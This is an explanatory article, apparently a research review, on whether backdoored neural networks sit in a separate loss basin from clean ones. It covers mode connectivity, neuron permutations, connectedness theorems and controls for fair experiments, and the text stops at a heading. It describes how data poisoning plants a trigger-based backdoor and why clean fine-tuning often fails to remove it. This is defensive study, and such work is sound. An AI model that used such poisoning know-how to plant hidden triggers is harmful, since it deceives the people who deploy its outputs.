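# Do backdoored neural networks sit in a separate loss basin from clean ones, and does that help remove backdoors?

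## Backdoors, weight space and loss basins

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that an attacker has trained into it. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output the attacker chose. For example, an image classifier might read road signs correctly but label a sign with a yellow sticker as "speed limit". Because training is expensive, many users download weights that someone else has trained or pay a supplier to do the training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that both practices can let a dishonest supplier plant a backdoor.

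Suppose a defender has a network that may contain a backdoor and a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples, but does not know what the trigger would look like. The obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the network on the clean examples in the hope that the backdoor fades. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this on two image datasets in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*. Fine-tuning nearly erased the backdoor on one dataset, but on the other, the trigger still worked more than half the time when clean images were scarce. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports the same failure even when fine-tuning used all the available clean data.

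The separate-basin hypothesis is one proposed explanation for why backdoors can survive fine-tuning. Under this hypothesis, a barrier of high loss separates the weights of backdoored networks from those of clean ones. Fine-tuning takes small, mostly downhill steps, so it would stay on the backdoored side.

The idea owes a good deal to *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022), which showed that if no straight line of low loss joins two networks, they rely on different mechanisms for their predictions. The hypothesis depends on something closer to the converse, that a network which uses the trigger and one which ignores it must have a loss barrier between them, and this does not automatically follow from the 2022 result.

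### How data poisoning plants a backdoor

Suppose an attacker uses data poisoning to plant a backdoor, starting with a training set of 50,000 images in ten classes. The attacker picks 2,500 of them, pastes a small bright square into the bottom-right corner of each, and changes the label to "aeroplane" whatever the picture shows. The attacker then trains a standard network on the mixture in the usual way. The training set now has thousands of frogs labelled "frog" and a few hundred frogs that have the square and are labelled "aeroplane". The network can fit both by learning the ordinary task plus one extra rule, that the square means aeroplane.

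The extra rule a backdoor adds is easy to learn. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked nine attacks during training, and in all nine the loss on poisoned examples dropped much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few passes through the data.

Backdoor attacks are evaluated by clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the attacker's chosen output. In the handwritten-digit version of the attack by Gu and colleagues, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered images. A buyer who tests such a network on held-out clean data will not detect the backdoor.

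Neither attack success nor clean accuracy is enough on its own to judge a repair. Randomly scrambling the weights would reduce attack success to roughly chance, but it would also ruin the network. A good repair lowers attack success and leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged. A low attack success rate only shows that the network no longer classifies images with the square as "aeroplane". It may still misclassify them, for example by labelling the frog as a truck.

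### Weights as a place, loss as a height

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The digit classifier above is tiny by current standards and has about 280,000 weights. Together, they are the coordinates of a single point in a space of 280,000 dimensions. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in that space.

The loss gives each point a height. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over examples. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes scores about 2.3, and a well-trained one scores close to zero. Gradient descent works out which way the ground slopes and takes a small step down, again and again:

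$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of data (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD), so two runs on the same data end with different weights. A minimum is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A basin is a region around a minimum that the weights cannot leave without the loss rising.

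For backdoors, it matters a lot which loss supplies the height. There are at least three candidates:

| Loss | Inputs | Labels used for scoring | Backdoored network | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | without trigger | correct | low | low |
| Backdoor loss | with trigger | attacker's | low | high |
| Repair loss | with trigger | correct | high | low |

On the map of clean loss, which is the only one the defender can draw, both networks stand on low ground.

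If the loss landscape were a simple bowl, enough fine-tuning on clean data would remove the backdoor, because gradient descent would reach the bottom from any starting point. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves this for strongly convex losses, which curve upward in every direction around one lowest point. The number of steps needed depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned.

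The loss of a deep network is not convex, but theorists have proved a weaker property for some model families, which Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) call "benign" in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. It means that all local minima are equally low, or at least that a path leads from each higher one to lower loss without the loss ever rising. This would not help the defender much, because such a path lowers the clean loss, and the backdoored network's clean loss is already about as low as it can get.

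This suggests that backdoors may survive fine-tuning without any loss barrier, because the clean loss is flat between the backdoored and clean weights. Fine-tuning follows the slope of the clean loss, so if that loss is equally low with and without the backdoor, nothing pulls the weights from one to the other. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* tends to support this explanation. In its account, ordinary fine-tuning fails to leave the "backdoor region", characterised by low backdoor loss, because it minimises only clean loss.

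This sort of flatness is certainly possible in weight space. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, point out that some weight changes barely alter a network's outputs on the inputs it actually receives but substantially alter them on others. They are not writing about backdoors, but for a defender with only clean data, those other inputs include triggered images. A loss barrier and a flat region would both leave the network where it was in weight space, but they call for different repairs.

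### Barriers and paths

To tell a wall from a floor, one has to look at the ground between two networks. Take two trained networks of the same architecture, with weights $A$ and $B$. Mixing them weight by weight gives a new network, $(1-t)A + tB$, which travels in a straight line from $A$ to $B$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends:

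$$\max_{0 \le t \le 1} L\big((1-t)A + tB\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(A) + L(B)\big)$$

Researchers measure the barrier by building the mixture at a series of values of $t$ and testing each one. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 evenly spaced values and notes that the peak tends to be near the middle. If there is no appreciable barrier, the two networks are linearly connected. The term goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which measured the barrier in error rate between two copies of one network after training them with different random data orders.

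The formula assumes that the two ends have about the same loss. That usually holds for clean loss, but backdoor loss differs between the ends by design. Suppose it is 0 at the backdoored network and 8 at the clean one. If the loss climbs steadily between them, with no hump, the formula still returns 8 − 4 = 4. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, use a variant that subtracts $(1-t)L(A) + tL(B)$ at each point instead of the plain average. This variant sensibly gives 0 for the same slope.

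Until 2018 the usual picture had each trained network at the bottom of its own valley, and straight lines seemed to confirm it. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained an image classifier called VGG-16 twice from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Halfway along the line between the two results, test error reached 90%, which is what blind guessing would score. Then they let the path bend. One of their paths was a quadratic Bézier curve:

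$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 A + 2t(1-t) M + t^2 B$$

The ends $A$ and $B$ stay fixed. A third set of weights $M$, the bend, pulls the curve towards itself without lying on it; halfway along, the curve is at $\tfrac14 A + \tfrac12 M + \tfrac14 B$. To train the bend, the algorithm repeatedly draws a random $t$, builds the network at that point of the curve, computes its loss on some data, and shifts $M$ to lower that loss. It stops when the loss no longer improves. The gradient for $M$ is scaled by $2t(1-t)$, so points near the middle of the curve move the bend most.

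Training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the trained curves. This is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a minimum that training finds. Two networks can be connected by more than one such path. Garipov and colleagues trained two one-bend paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, and the bends ended up 29.6 units apart, while the networks themselves were 50 units apart.

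Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found the same thing in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two minima, then adjusted each network to reduce its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain, until the chain followed a low-loss path. For their deepest network on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss on the path averaged 0.0026, compared with 0.0005 at the ends and 2.3 for an untrained network. Test error rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. The highest loss on the path was lower for deeper and wider networks. They concluded that the minima are best seen as points in one connected region of low loss.

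Finding a low-loss path proves that one exists, but failing to find one proves little, because a better search might succeed. The Bézier method minimises the average loss along the curve and could in principle leave a narrow spike of high loss, so one has to check the finished curve at many points.

All these networks were ordinary ones that did well on the same clean task. A backdoored network also does well on that task, so anyone who proposes a barrier in clean loss between it and a clean network has to say whether the barrier lies on every path between them or only on the straight line.

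### Neuron order and alignment

Part of what blocks the straight line is bookkeeping. A hidden neuron has no fixed place in its layer. Swap two neurons, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights along with it, and the network computes exactly the same function from a different point in weight space. For two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, a function $\sigma$ that acts on each neuron separately, and a matrix $P$ that reorders the neurons:

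$$W_2 P^{\top} \sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x)$$

This is a neuron permutation, and a layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ of them. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about $10^{3498}$ for a modest network with three layers of 512 neurons, compared with perhaps $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. Two training runs therefore have essentially no chance of ending with their neurons in the same order.

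Draxler and colleagues illustrate this problem with a toy example. A very small network has two hidden neurons, Alice and Bob, that do different jobs. Swapping them doesn't change the output. But halfway along the straight line between the original and the swapped network, both neurons are the same average of Alice and Bob, and the network can no longer do its task. With only two neurons, no curved path avoids this either. Adding a spare neuron, Charlie, makes the swap possible without the loss ever rising. Charlie takes over Bob's job, Bob takes over Alice's, Alice takes over Bob's old job from Charlie, and Charlie is spare again. Spare neurons like this may be why the loss can stay so low along paths between wide networks.

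Alignment permutes the neurons of one network so that they match those of another as closely as possible. Neurons can be matched by how they respond to the same inputs or, without any data, by their weights. Finding the best match by weights is computationally intractable in general, so Ainsworth and colleagues reorder one layer at a time until the match stops improving. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the barrier between independently trained, very wide ResNets (a common type of image classifier) to zero. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it cut the barrier by 67%.

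They read this as support for a 2021 conjecture by Rahim Entezari and colleagues that nearly all the networks SGD finds share one basin once reordering is allowed for. The evidence for this is limited. At ordinary widths, large barriers remain after alignment, as Kiss and colleagues also find. Ainsworth and colleagues themselves construct solutions that no permutation can connect, though SGD does not produce solutions of this kind. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that existing results show only that networks can be aligned pair by pair, which is weaker than finding each network a single order that connects it to all the others at once. It is therefore an assumption that clean networks share a single basin that a backdoored network might lie outside.

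Width also matters, because a loss barrier reported for a narrow network may not exist in a wide one. Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of ResNets 32 times wider than normal. Accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points without alignment, and by 5.1 with it.

How much this matters for a suspect network depends on which network it is compared with. Networks that descend from the same trained weights largely keep the same neuron order. Crisostomi (2026) explains in *Model Merging* that this is part of the reason fine-tuned models are so much easier to average than independent ones. One can therefore draw a straight line from a backdoored network to its own fine-tuned version and mostly trust the result. A line from a backdoored network to a clean one with a different random start would probably cross a high barrier at ordinary widths even if neither network had a backdoor, so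 the two networks should be aligned first and the result compared with that for a pair of clean networks.

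## What it means for two solutions to lie in separate basins

The meaning of "separate basins" depends on which loss is measured and which paths between the two networks are allowed. Some choices make it true by definition that every backdoored network sits in a separate basin from clean ones, and at least one makes this false for any network that is wide enough.

### The three losses as formulas

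Let $p_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ on input $x$. Write $\tau(x)$ for the same input with the trigger pasted on, and $y^*$ for the attacker's label. Each loss is an average over ordinary examples $x$ with correct labels $y$:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_w(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_w(y^* \mid \tau(x))\big]$$

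$$L_{\text{repair}}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_w(y \mid \tau(x))\big]$$

The averages for backdoor loss and repair loss leave out examples that already belong to the attacker's class, because $y$ and $y^*$ are the same label for those examples.

No network can score well on both backdoor loss and repair loss. On a triggered input, the probabilities of the correct label and the attacker's label add up to at most 1, so their product is at most 1/4. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

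$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(w) + L_{\text{repair}}(w) \ge \log 4 \approx 1.39,$$

which means that at least one of the two is always 0.69 or more. Any path from a working backdoor to a clean network therefore has to climb in backdoor loss and descend in repair loss, whatever the landscape looks like.

So if height is measured by backdoor loss, the hypothesis is only trivially true, because the clean network simply has a high loss rather than sitting at the bottom of a different basin. The attacker's training loss has much the same problem. With 2,500 poisoned images out of 50,000, as in the earlier example, that loss is $0.95\,L_{\text{clean}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{backdoor}}$. A clean network with a backdoor loss of 8 scores about 0.4 on it, while the backdoored network scores close to zero. This matters when reading the literature. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of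 Backdoor Defense* (2024), for instance, bases its claim of two basins on error measured on triggered inputs.

The loss landscape changes if the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes on triggered inputs with correct labels (true-trigger repair). When the loss on these inputs (repair loss) is added to the clean loss, the backdoored network has a much higher total than the clean one, so gradient descent has a slope to follow.

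That leaves clean loss, which is low for both networks. On this loss they could share a basin or lie in separate ones, so the hypothesis is best understood as a claim about clean loss.

### Four readings of the hypothesis

"Low" needs a threshold. For a threshold $\epsilon$, collect all the weights whose clean loss is no higher than that:

$$S_\epsilon = \{w : L_{\text{clean}}(w) \le \epsilon\}$$

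The sublevel set at level $\epsilon$ contains all network weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$. It is connected if a continuous path within the set joins every pair of its points. Otherwise it consists of separate pieces, and two networks in different pieces lie in separate basins at level $\epsilon$. Two networks in separate basins at a loss of 0.01 may share a basin at 0.1.

The choice of path then gives four readings:

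| Reading | Claim about clean loss | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | It rises on the straight line between the two networks | A flat line |
| Aligned | It rises on the straight line to every neuron permutation of the clean network | One permutation with a flat line |
| Any-path | It rises on every path, straight or curved, to every neuron permutation of the clean network | One low-loss path |
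| No-barrier | It stays low on some path while the attack success rate falls | A proof that no such path exists |

If the any-path reading is true of a pair of networks, so are the aligned and straight-line readings. The converse fails because a curved path can go around a hump in the loss, as Garipov and colleagues showed. The no-barrier reading is true exactly when the any-path reading is false, because the attack success rate must fall somewhere on any path from a backdoored network to a clean one.

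For the any-path reading, the height of the barrier is that of the lowest pass. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, defines it by taking the highest loss on each path, choosing the path that makes this as small as possible, and subtracting the loss of the higher end. In terms of clean loss:

$$\inf_{\gamma}\ \max_{0 \le t \le 1} L_{\text{clean}}(\gamma(t)) \;-\; \max\{L_{\text{clean}}(A),\, L_{\text{clean}}(B)\}$$

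Here $\gamma$ ranges over all continuous paths from $A$ to $B$. The straight line is one of them, so a straight-line measurement gives only an upper bound on this quantity.

The readings also differ in what they explain. Gradient descent doesn't have to follow a straight line, so a hump on the straight line between two networks doesn't trap it. Only a barrier on every path would confine a process that takes small downhill steps, and even then a large enough step could jump across. Under the straight-line reading, however, averaging the weights of the two networks would give a bad network. Under the no-barrier reading, nothing blocks the way out, and the defender has to find something that makes the weights move. Zhao and colleagues' repair method, which searches along a low-loss curve, relies on a path without a barrier.

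### A backdoor without a barrier

Consider a classifier that outputs a single score. A positive score means "aeroplane", the attacker's class, and a negative score means anything else:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + v \cdot s$$

The vector $x$ contains the ordinary features of the image, and $s$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The weights $w$ classify the image by its ordinary features, and the weight $v$ on the trigger is the backdoor. Suppose $w$ already classifies clean images well, $v$ is 5, and a typical frog scores −2. Adding the trigger raises the frog's score to −2 + 5 = 3, so the model classifies it as an aeroplane.

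Now slide $v$ from 5 down to 0 and leave $w$ alone. Every clean image has $s = 0$, so $v$ drops out of its score and the clean loss doesn't change at all. For the frog, the losses are as follows (a score $z$ means a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$ for "aeroplane"):

| $v$ | Clean loss | Backdoor loss | Repair loss | Label with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 3.05 | aeroplane |
| 3.03 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.34 | aeroplane |
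| 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.69 | tie |
| 0 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.13 | not aeroplane |

The backdoored network and the clean one are linearly connected in clean loss, so they share a basin under any definition of the term, even though only one has a backdoor.

Fine-tuning on clean data still fails. The gradient of the clean loss with respect to $v$ contains a factor of $s$, which is zero on every clean example, so the data never push $v$ in either direction. The only thing that moves it is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies $v$ by $1 - 0.1 \times 0.0005 = 0.99995$. After 10,000 steps,

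$$v = 5 \times 0.99995^{10{,}000} \approx 3.03,$$

and the triggered frog is still an aeroplane. For a defender with 2,500 clean images in batches of 125, that is 500 passes through the data. The backdoor stops working on this frog only when $v$ drops below 2, after about 18,300 steps.

Repair with the true trigger would be far quicker. If the defender trains $v$ on the triggered frog with its correct label, at the same learning rate, $v$ falls below 2 in about 40 steps. Both cases cover the same distance in weight space, but they differ in whether the loss slopes along it.

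The example is deliberately extreme. In a linear model, averaging the weights averages the scores, so a convex loss such as this one can never have a hump on a straight line. Lubana and colleagues similarly observe that any two solutions of $y = Wx$ can be interpolated, whatever mechanisms they use. They therefore say that their general finding, that networks with different mechanisms lack linear connectivity, has exceptions, which they call mainly theoretical. In a simplified analysis, they find that linear connectivity between different mechanisms requires mechanisms of similar complexity. Deep networks usually process the trigger and the ordinary features with some of the same neurons, so removing the backdoor in a straight line may well hurt performance on the clean task along the way.

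### A barrier without a difference in behaviour

The opposite case needs only two hidden neurons. The function relu$(z)$ returns $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\text{relu}(w_1 x) + a_2\,\text{relu}(w_2 x)$$

If $w_1 = a_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = a_2 = -1$, the network computes relu$(x)$ − relu$(-x)$, which equals $x$. One neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. Swapping the two neurons does not change the network's output.

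On the straight line between the two versions, each of the four weights shrinks to zero and then grows with the opposite sign. At a fraction $t$ of the way, the network computes $(1-2t)^2 x$, which is $x$ at both ends, $x/4$ a quarter of the way along, and 0 at the midpoint. With inputs 1 and −1, the squared-error loss rises from 0 to 0.56 at the quarter point and 1 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0.

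As with Alice and Bob, bending the path doesn't remove this barrier. To compute $x$, the network needs one neuron with a positive incoming weight and one with a negative incoming weight. During a swap, at least one of those weights must pass through zero. Its neuron then outputs nothing, and the other neuron can handle only one of the two inputs, so the loss is at least 0.5. The two copies of the same function therefore lie in separate basins even if curved paths are allowed. This is why the any-path reading in the table includes all neuron permutations of the clean network. Otherwise, two networks could count as separated when they differ only in the order of their neurons.

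A third neuron removes the barrier, as the spare neuron Charlie does in the example by Draxler and colleagues. Baturin gives the exact steps for ReLU networks. The spare neuron's outgoing weight starts at zero, so its incoming weight can change to 1, matching neuron 1, without affecting the output. Neuron 1's outgoing weight then shifts gradually to the spare, with neuron 1 keeping a share $1-t$ and the spare taking $t$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The output stays constant because the two neurons respond identically. Neuron 1 is now idle, and two more moves of the same kind complete the swap.

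Barriers like this are common in real networks too. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares transformers that all reach about 99% accuracy on the same number-theory task, and describes them as functionally equivalent. Across 1,225 pairs, the highest error along the straight line between two networks ranged from 18% to 89%, with a mean of 56%. No pair was linearly connected, though the neurons were not aligned before the comparison.

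Together, the linear classifier and the swapped neurons show that a barrier is neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in behaviour. The swapped neurons would also be a counterexample to the conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that partly inspired the hypothesis, but the conjecture covers only networks that lack a linear connection "up to architectural symmetries", meaning even after alignment. They prove it for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and support it with experiments on larger networks.

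### The inclusion argument

Toy networks can only show what is possible. For larger ones, there is a short argument against the any-path reading.

A backdoored network that passes a buyer's tests has low clean loss. It therefore belongs to $S_\epsilon$, the same set that contains the clean networks. Low backdoor loss is an additional condition, and it picks out a subset:

$$\{w : L_{\text{clean}}(w) \le \epsilon \text{ and } L_{\text{backdoor}}(w) \le \epsilon\} \subset S_\epsilon$$

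The networks with low clean loss and low repair loss form another subset of $S_\epsilon$. The two subsets cannot overlap if $\epsilon$ is below 0.69, because no network has both low backdoor loss and low repair loss. But if $S_\epsilon$ is connected, a path of low clean loss joins every backdoored network to every clean one, and the any-path reading is false.

The inclusion alone doesn't prove that such a path exists, since $S_\epsilon$ might be in several pieces, with the backdoored networks in one and the clean networks in another. But it replaces a question about backdoors with one that theorists had already studied for other reasons, namely when the set of low-loss solutions is connected. In their Proposition 2, Lubana and colleagues similarly conclude that, given enough overparameterisation (many more weights than fitting the data requires), a continuous low-loss path joins any two minimisers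 of the loss, even if the two networks rely on completely different mechanisms. They derive this from theorems by Nguyen and by Şimşek and colleagues. The argument for backdoors relies almost entirely on Nguyen's theorem.

### What the connectedness theorems require

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proved that every sublevel set of the training loss is connected if the first hidden layer has at least $2N$ neurons, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with any convex loss, including cross-entropy. The layers after the first must get steadily narrower, and the activation function must be something like leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through for negative inputs. For ordinary ReLU, every hidden layer needs at least $2N$ neurons.

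Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, cut the requirement for the first layer from $2N$ to $N+1$. The proof builds the path between networks $A$ and $B$ in three stages:

1. Change $A$'s first layer, without changing the network's output on the training data, until the layer has $N$ linearly independent patterns of response to the $N$ examples.
2. Since there are $N+1$ neurons and only $N$ examples, at least one neuron's responses are always a combination of the others'. Shift its outgoing weights onto those others, which makes it idle, and then move its incoming weights anywhere. Repeating this gives $A$ the same first layer as $B$, one neuron at a time, with the loss constant throughout.
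3. The remaining layers now receive the same linearly independent inputs in both networks. An earlier theorem shows that sublevel sets are always connected in that case.

The redundant neuron has the same role as the spare neuron in the swap above, but it only has to be redundant on the training examples. The theorem is therefore relevant to backdoors, because the path can connect networks that agree on the clean data but disagree on all other inputs, including triggered images.

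These networks are very wide. For 50,000 training images, the first layer would need 50,001 neurons. If the images are small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each, that layer would have about 154 million weights. A first layer of 512 neurons would satisfy the condition for at most 511 examples. Nguyen notes that the 2019 theorem doesn't directly apply to the convolutional networks that Garipov, Draxler and their colleagues connected in experiments. Furman and colleagues say the known guarantees against bad valleys in ordinary networks hold only under extreme overparameterisation.

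The set may still be connected in a network narrower than the required width, though. The 2021 note does prove that the set can be disconnected when a network has one hidden layer of $N$ neurons. The proof uses the determinant, which is zero exactly when a square matrix lacks full rank. If the network fits the data perfectly and there are as many linearly independent labels as hidden neurons, the matrix of hidden responses must have full rank. Swapping two neurons swaps two columns of this matrix and flips the sign of its determinant. Any continuous path between the two networks must therefore pass through a determinant of zero, where the network can't fit the data perfectly. But a task with ten classes has at most ten linearly independent labels, so the proof only covers networks with ten hidden neurons or fewer on such a task. The two theorems leave the question open for widths between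 ten and 50,000.

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove a different result that requires far fewer neurons. They start from the narrowest network that can reach zero loss and assume that its solution is unique apart from neuron permutations. If that network has three hidden neurons, it has six isolated solutions. Adding one neuron joins all six into one connected set of 60 flat pieces. In deeper networks, one extra neuron per hidden layer is enough to connect the solutions.

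However, every network in this connected set computes the same function, so the set cannot contain both a clean network and a backdoored one. Şimşek and colleagues also prove that, for certain smooth activation functions, the set contains every zero-loss solution, but this assumes data that cover the whole input space. Such data would include triggered images with correct labels, on which a network with a working backdoor would not have zero loss. Backdoors are possible because clean training data do not cover the whole input space. The guarantee can fail with finite data, and the paper cites an earlier example of a finite dataset on which overparameterised ReLU networks have isolated zero-loss solutions.

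Weight decay makes some solutions with equal clean loss better than others. In the linear example, the backdoored network with $v = 5$ has a small penalty that the clean one doesn't, so it is no longer optimal. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, study the optimal solutions of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and weight decay. These solutions form a finite number of isolated points at one critical width, merge in stages as the network gets wider, and become a single connected set by the time the width is one more than the number of examples. Kim and colleagues add that the uniqueness assumption made by Şimşek and colleagues doesn't hold in their setting.

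Baturin's theorem covers solutions that are good but not optimal, which suits backdoored networks better. It applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a different penalty, on the size of the outgoing weights. For any two networks below a given loss, it bounds how far above that loss a path between them must go. The bound shrinks with the width $m$ in proportion to $m^{-1/(n-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. This is useful with few inputs, but with 3,072 inputs, doubling the width would lower the bound by only about 0.02%, so it guarantees almost nothing for images. Measured barriers can be much smaller than the bound. In Baturin's own small-scale experiment, which compared 720 pairs of trained networks at widths of 16 or more, the loss never rose by more than 0.000017 along the best path found for each pair.

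### What a connected set leaves open

Even where the theorems apply, they prove only that a path exists, and that path may have a very large number of bends. Proposition 2 has the same limitation, and Lubana and colleagues use experiments to find out how simple the paths are.

The theorems also concern loss on the training examples, so a path might keep the loss low on all $N$ of them and still pass through networks that do badly on new images. This matters most when the defender has little data. With 2,500 clean examples, $N+1$ is only 2,501, so the clean loss landscape computed from those examples becomes connected at a much smaller width than the one computed from all 50,000 images. But the added paths may pass through networks that have merely memorised the 2,500 examples.

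A connected set also doesn't guarantee that training will travel through it. Nguyen points out that gradient descent can still get stuck at saddle points, which are flat places that are not minima, or fail because of a bad starting point. Furman and colleagues give an example using tree tensor networks, a family of models simpler than neural networks. In these models, every imperfect solution has a path to lower loss that never goes uphill. But the models can represent the parity function (whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even), which gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps. For parity on $n$ inputs, the landscape has a saddle so flat that the first several derivatives of the loss reveal no path down, and the number of derivatives needed to find one grows in proportion to $n$.

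The theory makes it unlikely that very wide backdoored and clean networks are separate in the any-path sense, in which no low-loss path of any shape connects them. It leaves the question open for networks of ordinary width. Backdoors could still survive fine-tuning even if such a path exists, because a backdoored network already has low clean loss and so has no downhill direction to follow.

### Controls for a fair test

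At ordinary widths, then, the question is one for experiment. Suppose a researcher measures the clean loss on a line between a backdoored network and a clean one and finds a large barrier. Several things other than the backdoor could have caused it, and a fair test needs to rule them out:

- Measure pairs of clean networks in exactly the same way. The backdoor can only explain whatever barrier remains beyond theirs. Pairs of backdoored networks are useful too, since a barrier of the same height between two networks with the same backdoor would suggest that the backdoor isn't the cause.
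- Compare networks with a shared starting point and networks with different ones, because linear connectivity typically needs either shared early training or alignment, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes.
- Align the neurons and report the barrier before and after.
- Keep the architecture, width and optimiser the same. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) shows that, in narrow networks, the set of zero-loss solutions can split into pieces and different optimisers can end up in different ones, with a real barrier between them.
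- Record all three losses at every point on the path, as well as clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean loss shows whether there is a barrier, and the other two show where the backdoor stops working.

Neural networks have other symmetries besides neuron permutations. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. Lubana and colleagues argue that only permutations matter here. Training with weight decay tends to balance the sizes of the layers' weights, so it almost never produces the unbalanced copies that such rescaling creates. It does produce permuted copies, because a permuted starting point is just as likely as the original and leads to the same solution with its neurons reordered.

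Aligning two networks by their neurons' responses to clean inputs can fail when one of them has a backdoor. A neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive on all clean inputs, so it can't be matched by its responses to them. It would be sensible to repeat the alignment with triggered inputs, although Lubana and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in a similar small-scale check.

Kiss and colleagues found a further complication by looking at the best points on the line between two networks instead of the worst. They aligned 50 pairs of clean ResNets, each 16 times wider than normal, and mixed the weights of each pair in the ratio nine to one. On average, the mixture's test accuracy was 0.18 percentage points higher than that of the network with the larger share. When they chose the mixing ratio on separate validation data, the test loss was 0.222, against 0.235 for the original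 networks. Moving in a random direction gave no such gain, and neither did the nine-to-one mixture without alignment. At one or two times the normal width, the gain was negligible.

The dip doesn't change the size of the barrier, which depends on the highest loss along the line. But a small fall in clean loss near the backdoored end of a line is no sign of repair, because clean pairs show the same fall. The mixtures also gave the same label as the nearer network on about 9,880 of 10,000 test images. Kiss and colleagues didn't test backdoored networks, but if the same thing happens there, a defender who picks the point on the line with the best clean accuracy could end up with a mixture that is nine-tenths the backdoored network and still responds to the trigger.

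## Experiments on networks that rely on a planted cue

Experiments with planted cues, not backdoors, inspired the separate-basin hypothesis. Lubana and colleagues marked training images with a small cue that gave away the correct label. A network trained on such images can learn to rely on the cue instead of the rest of the image. They compared the weights of these networks with those of networks trained without the cue, then tried to remove the reliance on it by fine-tuning.

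### Mechanisms as invariances

Two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. One might recognise a boat by its shape and another by the water around it. To make this precise, Lubana and colleagues treat each image as the product of independent ingredients, such as shape, background and cue. An intervention changes one ingredient and leaves the rest alone. A network is invariant to the intervention if the change doesn't raise its loss:

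$$L(w; D) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\, L(w; D_{i \to \alpha})$$

Here $D$ is a dataset, $D_{i \to \alpha}$ is the same dataset with ingredient $i$ set to $\alpha$, and the average is over random values of $\alpha$. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

Testing interventions one at a time is enough only if they are independent. In that case, a network that ignores each of two interventions also ignores both together. If one intervention rotated an object clockwise and another rotated it back, a network sensitive to rotation would react to each alone but not to the pair.

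By this definition, a backdoored network is never mechanistically similar to a clean one, because adding the trigger raises the loss of the backdoored network only. A single difference of this kind makes two networks dissimilar, no matter how many invariances they share. The definition concerns only behaviour, so two networks with quite different internal calculations still count as similar if they are invariant to the same changes in the input.

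### The box-cue images

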